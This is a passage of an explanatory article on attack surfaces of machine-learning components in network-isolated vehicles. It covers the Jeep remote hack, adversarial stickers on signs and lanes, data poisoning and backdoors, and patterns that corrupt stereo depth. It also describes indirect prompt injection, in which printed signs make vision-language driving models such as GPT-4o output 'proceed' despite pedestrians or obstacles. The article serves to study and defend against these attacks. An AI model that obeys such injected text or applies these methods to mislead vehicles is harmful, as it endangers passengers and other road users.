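# Attack surfaces of machine-learning components in network-isolated vehicles

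## What network isolation means in a vehicle

A network-isolated vehicle has no working data link to outside networks while it drives. Isolation is a security measure, since a remote attacker cannot send commands to a vehicle that has no connection. But a vehicle that drives itself or helps a human to drive still carries machine-learning models, along with the cameras, laser scanners, radar and microphones that supply their input. Isolation therefore removes part of the vehicle's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can feed something into a system, read something out of it or alter it. How much it removes depends on which models the vehicle carries, where they get their input and which connections are cut.

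### The models on board and where their input comes from

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, names three main components of its driving software in its safety report (Waymo, 2020). Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which times laser pulses to measure distance) to identify the objects around the car and determine their speed and direction. Behaviour prediction estimates what each object will do next, and the planner uses both results to plot a path. An error in perception therefore affects the later components. For example, the planner cannot steer around a pedestrian that the perception component did not detect.

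The cars also have microphones that pick up sirens from hundreds of feet away. They carry a detailed three-dimensional map of each area, which Waymo makes before the cars drive there. A car finds its position by comparing this map with live sensor data, and uses satellite positioning, which is an open radio input, only as a supplement.

Some companies want to replace the chain with a single network. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" systems that take in raw sensor data and output steering commands. Waymo told Axios that it had tried such tools and that a pure end-to-end system did not meet its safety bar. For an attacker, the input is the same in both designs, but a pure end-to-end system has no separate list of detected objects for other software to check.

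A vehicle may carry other models besides those that drive it.

| Model | Task | Input while the vehicle drives |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Find and classify objects, lanes, signs and signals | Exterior cameras, lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors, exterior microphones |
| Prediction | Estimate how other road users will move | The output of perception, the stored map |
| Planning | Choose a path and a speed | The output of perception and prediction, the stored map, the destination |
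| Driver monitoring | Judge whether the driver is paying attention | Cabin camera |
| Voice control | Turn speech into commands | Cabin microphones |
| Intrusion detection | Flag abnormal messages inside the vehicle | Traffic on the vehicle's internal wiring |

Almost everything in the right-hand column comes from the vehicle or its immediate surroundings. The main exceptions are satellite positioning signals, live traffic information, messages from other vehicles where a car can receive them, and voice systems that send recordings to a server for processing. Intrusion detection is both a defence and a target. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attackers got intrusion detectors to classify malicious traffic as harmless.

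The number and kind of sensors vary considerably between makers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, lists indicative counts of 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla's current cars. It lists 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radars and external microphones for Waymo's sixth generation, and 12 cameras, 8 lidar units, 6 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors for Baidu's RT6 robotaxi, also as indicative counts.

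Adding sensors gives an attacker more targets, but it also gives the vehicle more ways to detect contradictory readings. Whether the added sensors make the vehicle safer from attack depends partly on when the software merges their data. Gupta and Passerone point out that if the software merges raw data or intermediate features, a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the combined data before anything has checked it. If the software processes each sensor's data separately and merges only the results, it can compare those results first, but it loses some of the benefit of analyzing all the data together.

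### Four degrees of isolation

A car has many radio receivers besides its cellular modem. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) found that a 2014 Jeep Cherokee had receivers for the key's anti-theft chip, the remote key fob, the tyre-pressure sensors, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, AM, FM and satellite radio, satellite positioning and the cellular network.

They considered the cellular link the most useful of these to an attacker because of its range. The anti-theft receiver processes little more than an identification code, and only from very close by. The tyre-pressure receiver also offers little, although other researchers had permanently disabled one by radio. Bluetooth runs on a large body of software with a history of flaws. Broadcast radio mostly becomes sound, but the car also has to interpret the text that stations send with their programmes.

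"Isolated" can describe at least four arrangements, and the cellular link is what separates them.

| Arrangement | Cellular receiver | Other receivers | What the protection rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radio modem | None | Key, tyre pressure, broadcast radio and satellite positioning stay on; so do Bluetooth and Wi-Fi if the car has them | Missing hardware |
| Modem disabled or SIM removed | Silent if the modem has no power; still listening, without a subscription, if only the SIM is gone | The same | A setting or a card that someone can restore |
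| Connection only when needed | On for short periods | The same | How rarely the vehicle connects, and to what |
| Connected, with the driving computer separated internally | On all the time | The same | The barriers inside the vehicle |

A vehicle is strictly network-isolated only if it has no modem or its modem does not work. A vehicle that connects when it needs to is isolated between connections. A vehicle that relies on internal separation is connected, but its designers have tried to isolate the driving computer, which runs the perception and driving models.

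A vehicle without a modem can still go online if a passenger's phone shares its internet connection over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. Strict isolation therefore has to cover these links too, at least where they carry data from elsewhere. Of the remaining receivers, the one for satellite positioning can feed the driving software directly. In Waymo's cars, it supplements the position that the car works out from its map and sensors. The others mostly serve the locks, tyres and entertainment system. They matter to the driving models indirectly, because a nearby attacker might use them to gain access to the vehicle's electronics.

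### The attack on the Jeep

The case for isolation owes much to Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek's attack on the Jeep, which used a weakness that was already several years old. Control units in a car exchange short messages over shared wiring called the CAN bus. In its basic form, the bus has no authentication, so a unit cannot tell who sent a message. In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego stopped a car's engine and affected its brakes by injecting messages into its CAN bus. Critics replied that an attacker with physical access could just as well cut a cable. A year later, the same groups broke in remotely, through Bluetooth and the car's cellular unit among other routes, but they did not name the car or publish the details. When Miller and Valasek demonstrated wired attacks on a Ford and a Toyota, Toyota responded that its concern,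 and the industry's, was remote attack from outside the vehicle.

Miller and Valasek compared the designs of many cars and chose the Jeep Cherokee because it had a large attack surface, a simple internal layout and several features that let software move the car. Its head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, handled the cellular connection and was also wired to both of the car's CAN buses. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported at the time that some of these units ran services that listened for traffic on the Sprint mobile network. Miller and Valasek took over the head unit through this network. A second chip between the head unit and the buses prevented it from sending arbitrary CAN messages, so they reprogrammed that chip. They could then send messages to the units that controlled the engine, brakes and steering.

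Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, wrote that he could do this from his living room to any of 1.4 million vehicles in the United States if it was switched on. That figure is the number of vehicles later recalled; the 2015 paper's estimate of vulnerable vehicles was in the hundreds of thousands. He added that the pair had attacked their own Jeep hundreds of times without the car ever reporting a problem to Chrysler.

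The two researchers had only limited control of the Jeep. When its brake unit received contradictory messages about emergency braking, it switched off collision prevention instead of acting on them, and the researchers could fully control the steering only at low speed. Fowler (2016) reported that a year later they made the same car turn sharply at speed by sending false messages on its internal network that overrode the correct ones.

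The unpatched Jeeps provide good evidence for isolation. On 24 July 2015, the day of the recall, Sprint blocked the long-distance traffic that had let an attacker reach any vulnerable car in the country. After that, Valasek and Miller wrote, anyone attacking an unpatched Jeep had to be close to it and use its Wi-Fi or a small private base station. The software in those cars was as weak as before, so the block alone reduced the attack's range.

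Miller and Valasek's attack is much weaker evidence about machine learning, because it did not deceive a model. They imitated messages that normally came from the car's own control units, such as the parking assistant, and the steering responded because the car was built to park itself. The attack bypassed the data from the car's camera and other sensors. A vehicle without a modem is safe from that attack over the cellular network, but it may still be vulnerable to a misleading sign placed beside the road.

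### Waymo's claim and the objection to it

In January 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that the company's cars communicated with the outside world only when they needed to, so "there isn't a continuous line that's able to be hacked". The Drum reported the remark under the headline *Google takes self-driving cars offline to prevent hacking*, which overstated the isolation Krafcik had described. Gardner Business Media's *Waymo Touts Its Hack-Resistant Autonomous Driving System* mentions brief connections for such things as traffic updates, and a second advantage, that the car keeps working when the external network fails. According to the German trade paper Automobilwoche, Krafcik used the word autonomous to mean that a car would operate without a constant link to the cloud as well as without a human driver.

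Intel's *Missteps in Securing Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), an article on the company's website, quotes the same sentence without naming Waymo and calls the measure ineffective. Security staff often learn to treat risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and impact, so halving the vulnerability appears to halve the risk. The article compares this halving to building a wall around half a village, which bandits walk around. On this view, an attacker treats a car that is usually offline as a slow network and waits until it connects.

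A car that connects only occasionally can still be compromised if the same weakness is exposed each time, because malicious code needs only one connection to get in and can act after the link has closed. Short connections do limit some attacks, since an attacker who wants to steer a car in real time needs the link to last as long as the manoeuvre. How a car connects also matters, perhaps more than how long it spends online. The Jeep had a service that waited for incoming traffic, whereas a car that briefly contacts one known server and accepts nothing else exposes far less to an attacker. A car with no modem avoids this risk because it never makes such a connection.

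Waymo later described a different kind of protection. *Cybersecurity*, a Waymo web page from about 2019, stated that steering, braking and controllers "are isolated from outside communication", and that the driving computer and stored maps were protected from the car's wireless systems. An undated version says more cautiously that these parts are "designed to be isolated". It also describes redundant, encrypted cellular connections to an operations centre, which the car can ask for more information about road conditions while remaining responsible for the driving. In that version, Waymo claims that the car does not depend on these connections and that they do not lead to the controls, but no longer claims that they are absent most of the time.

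Tesla has taken a similar position. Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, told US lawmakers that the driving controls sit in a central layer "that cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*.

Such statements are hard to check from outside, and they call for caution because the Jeep also had a barrier. The chip between its head unit and its CAN buses was a gateway, a unit that decides which messages may pass between networks. It failed because it accepted new software without verifying where the software came from. Miller notes that a Chinese research group, Keen Security Lab, got past the gateway of a Tesla Model S in the same way, and that Tesla then added the missing check. He doubts that he and Valasek would have gone on to the steering and brakes if the Jeep's gateway had made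 that check. A gateway can therefore work if nobody on the exposed side can rewrite its software.

Newer vehicle designs change where network isolation has to be enforced. In the older layout, as Sghaier and colleagues describe it, many small control units each do one job and a central gateway passes messages between them. In the newer layout, a few zone controllers report to a single high-performance computer that coordinates functions across the whole vehicle. Their paper examines how far the cellular unit exposes that computer to the outside. Where one computer runs both the connected features and the driving, software inside it has to keep them separate.

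### Attacks on a model

The Jeep's attackers needed a flaw in ordinary software. A machine-learning model can fail with no such flaw, because some inputs lead it to a wrong answer even though every line of code runs as intended. An input that someone has made or altered for this purpose is an adversarial input. The standard definition starts from a trained model $f_\theta$ with internal parameters $\theta$, an input $x$ such as a camera image, and the correct answer $y$. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

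$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The attacker tries to make the model as wrong as possible while keeping the change no larger than $\varepsilon$. The subscript $p$ sets how the change is measured. With $p=\infty$, for example, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, and if $\varepsilon$ is small, a person comparing the two images sees no difference. An adversarial patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern, may change the scene as strongly as the printer or screen allows, but only within one area.

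Solving the problem directly requires knowing $\theta$. An attacker who knows it can make a white-box attack, in which he calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Without $\theta$ the attack is black-box, and Gupta and Passerone distinguish several ways to carry it out. The attacker can query the target many times and use either the confidence scores it returns or only its final decisions. He can also design the input on a surrogate model that he owns, since inputs that fool one model often fool another. The surrogate method needs no contact with the target vehicle until the finished input is in front of its camera.

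Poisoning works on the model instead of the input. The attacker adds, alters or relabels examples in the training data so that training itself produces bad parameters. If $D$ is the honest data, $\Delta$ the attacker's contribution and $\theta(D\cup\Delta)$ the parameters that training yields from both, he solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta(D\cup\Delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\Delta|\le b ,$$

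where $L_{\text{target}}$ is the error on the inputs he cares about and $b$ is the number of examples he can afford. He must also keep the data similar enough to $D$ to pass the developer's checks. Making a model worse across the board generally takes broad access to the data, whereas a few well-chosen examples can be enough to spoil its answers on particular inputs. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor: the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, for instance a certain sticker on a stop sign.

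Model extraction is the theft of a model, either by copying its structure and parameters or by training an imitation that produces similar outputs. An attacker can do this by querying the model repeatedly, taking the hardware or software apart, or measuring side effects of the computation such as its timing and power consumption. Extraction does not change how the car drives, but a good copy gives the attacker something close to white-box access to a model that was previously a black box.

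### Inputs, models and data

Gupta and Passerone group these attacks by the part of the system they target. They started with sixteen known points of attack on biometric recognition systems, which also use a trained model to make decisions from sensor data. They mapped these points onto a vehicle's perception system and arrived at three attack surfaces. The input surface consists of what the sensors record and any data that arrives through external interfaces while the model runs. The model surface covers the model's architecture, parameters and configuration, and the machinery that executes them. The data surface covers everything used for training, testing and calibration, as well as stored operational data.

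They place eight attacks on these surfaces. The attacks on the input surface are adversarial inputs and the interception of messages between components. Those on the model surface are extraction, tampering with the model's logic, side-channel measurement, and membership inference, which reveals whether a given example was in the training set. Those on the data surface are poisoning and data theft. An attack can cross from one surface to another, as poisoning does when altered data changes the model's parameters.

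They judge the input surface to be the most exposed in practice, since a printed patch or a light source costs little and requires no access to the model or its training. This is a qualitative comparison of published attacks, and it reflects how easy an attack is to attempt more than how often it would succeed against a moving vehicle. It covers systems that sense the road but not driver monitoring, voice control or intrusion detection, although the same division of attack surfaces fits those fairly well.

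Isolation affects the input, model and data surfaces differently. On the input surface, it blocks messages from outside networks but leaves the sensors as exposed as before. On the model surface, it prevents queries over the network, but someone who has the driving computer on a workbench can query the model directly. On the data surface, its effect depends largely on timing, because a poisoned model may already be in the car when someone removes the modem. The effect of isolation on any attack depends on whether the attacker needs the network to prepare it, to deliver it, or not at all.

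## Objects, markings and text placed in the camera's view

An attacker can change what a vehicle's camera captures without using a network at any stage. They can design a pattern on their own computer, print it and leave it beside the road, where every passing vehicle will record it. The main difficulty is fooling a moving vehicle's model through a camera they do not control, usually without knowing the model's parameters.

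### Preparing an attack away from the vehicle

The attacker chooses a surrogate model that does the same job as the model in the vehicle, such as a freely available object detector or a sign classifier the attacker has trained on public photographs. Because the attacker knows the surrogate's parameters, he can use a white-box attack to optimise a pattern against it away from the vehicle. He then prints the pattern and places it in the scene.

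*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes constraints that apply to printed patterns but not to digital ones. An attacker can alter a road sign but not the trees behind it, so the optimisation uses a mask to confine the changes to the sign. The changes must be strong enough for a camera to register, which makes them visible to people too, but the attacker can shape them to look like graffiti. The optimisation objective also penalises colours that printers reproduce badly.

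The pattern must then work on a model the attacker has never had access to. Adversarial inputs designed for one model often work on others too. Eykholt's group designed stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO, a widely used object detector. According to Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, the same stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture.

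The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task on similar data come to rely on similar features, so a change that misleads one of them pushes the others in roughly the same direction. For a small change $\delta$, the effect on the target model's loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{target}}(x+\delta)-L_{\text{target}}(x)\;\approx\;\|\delta\|_2\,\|g_{\text{target}}\|_2\,\cos\varphi .$$

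Here $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the target's loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\varphi$ is the angle between that gradient and the change the attacker computed on a surrogate model. If the two models had nothing in common, $\cos\varphi$ would be close to zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.1 would still be a poor match, but it would make the attacker's change nearly 40 times as effective as random noise of the same strength. The approximation breaks down for large, visible patterns, so it explains why attacks tend to transfer but does not predict how often a given sticker will succeed.

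Transfer is also unreliable. A pattern that always works on the surrogate may work only occasionally on the target, and an attacker without access to the target cannot measure the difference in advance. Eykholt and colleagues obtained their main results on the same classifiers they had used to design their patterns, and left attacks on unknown models as an open question. A copy of the vehicle's own model, taken from its driving computer, would be a better surrogate than any public model.

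### The dispute over changing viewpoints

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such patterns posed little threat to cars. A car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches, and they argued that a pattern that works at one distance will fail at most others, for instance because fine detail blurs when the sign is far away. A detector that misread the sign in a few frames would therefore read it correctly in the rest, and a simple majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

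To test this, they altered photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At these distances, the small prints looked about as large as real signs a few metres from a car. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the effect had almost disappeared. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs, though on one approach it reported a sports ball for two frames.

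These results supported a weaker claim than the paper's title. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to lower its detection rate further. Some patterns also behaved in the opposite way. Those designed against a separate sign classifier were coarser, and one method cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% for unaltered signs to 47% at 0.5 metres, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. That comparison used only 30 signs, but it suggests that different patterns work best at different distances, as Lu and colleagues acknowledged. They ended by asking whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

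Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, told Quartz for *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* that the altered signs clearly interfered with the detector. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University said that a more sophisticated attacker would design the pattern for different angles from the start. Within a week, Athalye (2017) had done so in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website. He agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. His example was a photograph of a cat, altered so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging it by only 0.2% restored the correct label, but the image had been optimised for only one view.

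The method that he and his co-authors developed is called expectation over transformation, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) set it out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker first describes the conditions under which the camera might see the object, as a distribution $T$ of transformations: changes of distance, angle and lighting, camera noise, errors in printing. He then looks for the altered object $x'$ that solves

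$$\max_{x'}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen wrong label $y^{*}$, averaged over all these conditions. The second term is the average visible difference $d$ between the altered object and the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The attacker cannot evaluate every possible view, so at each step the program samples views at random, calculates how the pattern should change for each and applies the average change.

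Suppose a car's camera captures a stop sign equally often from 20, 10 and 5 metres, and an attacker wants the classifier to label it "speed limit". He compares two patterns. The invented figures below are the probabilities the classifier assigns to that label at each distance for each pattern, followed by the average of their natural logarithms.

| Pattern | 20 m | 10 m | 5 m | Average log-probability |
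|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, optimised for 10 m only | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −2.85 |
| B, optimised for all three distances | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.46 |

At 10 metres alone, pattern A is better, with a log-probability of −0.02 against −0.51 for pattern B. Averaged over the three distances, B is much better, because the logarithm heavily penalises the views in which A almost never works. B also defeats the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed, because it makes "speed limit" the most probable answer at every distance, whereas A succeeds in only about a third of the frames.

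Making a change more robust can also make it more visible, and the second term penalizes visibility. If A changes the sign's appearance by 2 units and B by 6, then with $\lambda=0.1$ the scores are −3.05 for A and −1.06 for B, and the attacker still prefers B. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.6, A scores higher. An attacker who wants a nearly invisible change may therefore have to accept one that works from only a single distance.

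Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs in this way and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. For 200 computer-generated textures on three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some of them. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2, and it labelled the baseball an espresso in 59.

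This refuted the general argument that a changing viewpoint protects a classifier, but it did not show whether the same attack would work against a car. The classifier was Inception-v3, which recognises everyday objects and is not a driving system, and the researchers knew its parameters. The range of views was also narrow. In the tests with photographs, the size of the image varied between 0.9 and 1.4 times the original, whereas a sign viewed from an approaching car appears ten times as large at 5 metres as at 50. Athalye and colleagues note that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and that a wider range generally requires a more visible change.

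In December 2017, three of the four Illinois researchers answered their own question, at least partly. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects, though the changes had to be large.

### Stickers on signs

Eykholt and colleagues applied the argument to road signs. Their objective resembles Athalye's, but because simulation can miss physical effects, they used real photographs of signs at various distances and angles as well as simulated changes. They built two sign classifiers. One recognised 17 common American signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. The other used a German collection, into which they had put American stop signs, and was right 95.7% of the time.

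In stationary tests, researchers photographed altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, about 1.5 to 12 metres away. A poster that covered the whole stop sign with a subtle pattern made the American classifier report a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 positions. A few black and white stickers on a real stop sign did the same. Stickers that imitated graffiti worked in two thirds of the positions.

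For the moving tests, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car, started recording about 75 metres from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The poster produced the false speed limit in every frame they checked and the black and white stickers in 84.8% of them, so a majority vote across those frames would also have produced the false limit. Similar stickers designed for the second classifier succeeded in 80% of the stationary positions and 87.5% of the frames checked in the moving test. Both classifiers recognised unaltered signs reliably, and the American one made no mistakes on them in the moving test, so the stickers almost certainly caused the errors.

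The researchers made the task easier by using classifiers whose parameters they knew and by cutting the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. With a partly random crop, the stickers produced the intended label in about 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the other. A car also has to find a sign before classifying it, which is why the later work on YOLO matters. The stickers deceived research classifiers that no production car used, although MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* described them as having deceived a self-driving car.

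In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee tested production hardware by sticking a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, which changed the shape of one digit. The Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate when its adaptive cruise control was on. A newer Mobileye camera did not make the same mistake in McAfee's limited tests. The altered sign was still easy for a person to read, and the tape was much cruder than the patterns Athalye and Eykholt had calculated.

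### Markings on the road

Lane markings are a different sort of target because they guide the steering continuously. In 2019, Adith Boloor and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis attacked end-to-end driving networks by painting black lines on the road in a driving simulator. The lines were very effective on right turns, where they could send the simulated car off its path, and less effective on straight roads. These networks were also research models, but the result showed that an attacker might not need an intricate pattern if a few plain lines could resemble a different road layout.

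The best-known test on a real car is described in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Tencent Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The lab had already broken into Autopilot remotely and reported the flaws to Tesla before it tested the system's vision models. The researchers did not need a surrogate model. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, they had full administrative access to the Autopilot computer, running software version 18.6.1, and used an optimisation algorithm to make adversarial inputs for lane recognition and the automatic wipers.

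The researchers first tried to make the car miss a real lane, but Autopilot's lane recognition proved robust, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines. Leftlane News, in *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, reported that a system that readily recognises faint markings may also recognise markings that are not there. When the researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, the vision module detected a lane with high confidence, according to a passage of the report in Nexa's mailing-list post *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. They then put three small stickers on the road, and the car steered towards the opposing lane.

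In a statement that The Drive published in *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, Tesla objected that the researchers had altered the road and pointed out that drivers must step in when Autopilot makes a mistake. MIT Technology Review reported that a spokesperson called the attack unrealistic. The point about drivers has some force for a driver-assistance system if the driver is watching and has time to react, but it does not apply to a robotaxi with no driver. Altering the road is also a natural way for an attacker to mislead a camera, since it can be done without touching the car.

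The test gives less evidence about how easily an outsider could design such stickers. Keen Lab had examined the software of the system it attacked, in a version that is now several generations old. However, delivering the attack required no connection to the car, and the target was a production model in a production car.

### Text that acts as a command

Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, which takes images and written questions as input and answers in words. Because such a model can read, an attacker can put up a sign with an instruction on it, and the model may follow the instruction as if it came from the vehicle's operator. Sign classifiers are not open to this attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

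*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on drones, on the research driving system DriveLM and on a small robotic car. DriveLM gives the model images from six cameras, asks a chain of questions about the scene and derives an action such as braking or turning left. In a typical test, pedestrians cross in front of a stationary car. The correct action is to brake, and the attacker's sign is meant to make the car drive on or turn.

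An arbitrary sign often fails. In one example, DriveLM ignored a sign with the word "Proceed" and obeyed a sign with the same word in different colours. The researchers therefore automated the design. A language model suggested short phrases, the target model responded to each of them on a set of images, and the language model used the results to suggest better ones. A search program then chose a phrase together with the colours of the letters and background, keeping the combinations that worked and trying others like them. Formally, the search looks for the sign $\pi$ that solves

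$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f\big(p,\,g(I_i;\pi)\big)=y_i^{*}\big],$$

where $g(I_i;\pi)$ is image $I_i$ with the sign inserted, $p$ is the question that the driving system asks, $f$ is the model's answer and $y_i^{*}$ is the answer the attacker wants. The sum counts the images on which the sign succeeds. As in expectation over transformation, one design has to work from many views, but this search needs only the model's answers and not its parameters.

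With GPT-4o as the model, the signs succeeded on 81.8% of the DriveLM images used to design them and on almost the same share of held-out images. In separate trials on the robotic car, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the model would normally output an instruction to stop. The researchers placed a printed sign on or beside the obstacle and counted how often the model output an instruction to proceed, using photographs from the car's camera under different lighting. They also ran every test on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model whose parameters anyone can download.

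| Test | Model | Attacker's answer without the sign | Attacker's answer with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, images held back from the design | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, images held back from the design | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
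| Robotic car, sign beside the obstacle | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The InternVL results are more relevant to a network-isolated vehicle because the researchers ran that model on a local computer. GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so a vehicle without a connection could not use it while driving. On DriveLM, InternVL performed poorly even with no sign present, giving the dangerous answer on a third of the images. The sign added 18 percentage points, and both figures varied by about 15 points. This effect is much smaller than a reader might infer from the 81.8%.

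Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's higher success rate on GPT-4o to the model's better ability to read text. In one robotic-car trial, GPT-4o's output warned that the car could collide with something if it moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual DriveLM examples, and one sign overrode a real stop sign in the same scene. If better reading makes a model easier to command, on-board models could become more vulnerable as they improve, unless their makers train them not to follow such text automatically.

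Text was also much more effective than a conventional adversarial patch. In a simulation of a drone choosing a rooftop to land on, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded against a third model, LLaVA, in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%.

None of these models came from a production car, and neither of the two driving models had been trained specifically for driving. The attacker in these experiments could query the same model that the vehicle used and knew the wording of the questions that the driving system asked. If a vehicle's maker had used a public model, an attacker could query a copy at home without access to the vehicle. A maker's own model would be harder to attack this way. The paper's claim that its signs transfer well refers to new images. The researchers did not test whether a sign designed for one model also works on another.

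A car has to respond to road workers who hold up signs, so the model cannot ignore all text, even though that would stop the attack. The car also cannot authenticate the person holding a sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to assess whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. At a pedestrian crossing, that could mean a separate check that prevents the car from moving while people are in the way, regardless of what the language model has read.

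### Patterns that corrupt stereo depth

Some patterns mislead a vehicle about distance instead of about what an object is. A stereo system uses two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted from one image to the other, which is called the disparity. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, a point with disparity $d$ lies at a distance of

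$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}.$$

With $f=1000$ pixels and $B=0.3$ metres, a disparity of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away. If the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, each stripe looks like its neighbours, and the software can match a stripe in one image with the wrong stripe in the other. Disparities of 40 and 20 pixels fit the images about as well as one of 30, but they put the object at 7.5 and 15 metres. The error comes from the geometry, so it can affect a hand-written matching algorithm as well as a neural network.

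A team led by Sara Rampazzi of the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle ahead by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. The opposite error, which makes an obstacle appear farther away, could delay necessary braking.

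The team tested its work in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed test site. The university's announcement does not name a production car or give success rates, so it shows that the effect occurs on real equipment but not how often. The full study is due at a computer security conference in November 2026. Rampazzi points out that the problem can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects contain the same kind of pattern.

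Earlier work suggests that repeating a texture is not always enough to deceive stereo matching. In *DepthVanish* (2025), simple repeated textures worked poorly as physical patches, but the attack became effective when the researchers optimised the spacing of the stripes together with their texture. The optimised patches worked against two research networks for stereo matching, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and against a commercial Intel depth camera. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), Zhao, Huai and colleagues cover the whole surface of an object instead of using a patch, leaving the matching software less unaltered surface to work with.

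*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that patches built from simple visual structures, such as repeated blocks, transferred better to unknown models than patches whose individual pixels had been optimised. The geometry would suggest this result, since a pattern that exploits the ambiguity of stereo matching does not depend much on any one network's parameters. The researchers confirmed the effect with a ground vehicle that carried two cameras at about the height of an SUV's roof and drove up to the patches. The vehicle had no lidar, so they had to estimate the true distances from the images.

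A car with lidar also measures distance directly, so its software could detect the contradiction if it compares the two measurements before acting on them. The Florida team instead changed the depth estimation. For conventional algorithms, it added a step that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches, and for neural networks, it modified the models to respond differently to such patterns. Both changes run on board, so they would work without a network connection, and they would protect against errors caused by ordinary fences as well as deliberate attacks.

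## Light, radio and sound directed at the sensors

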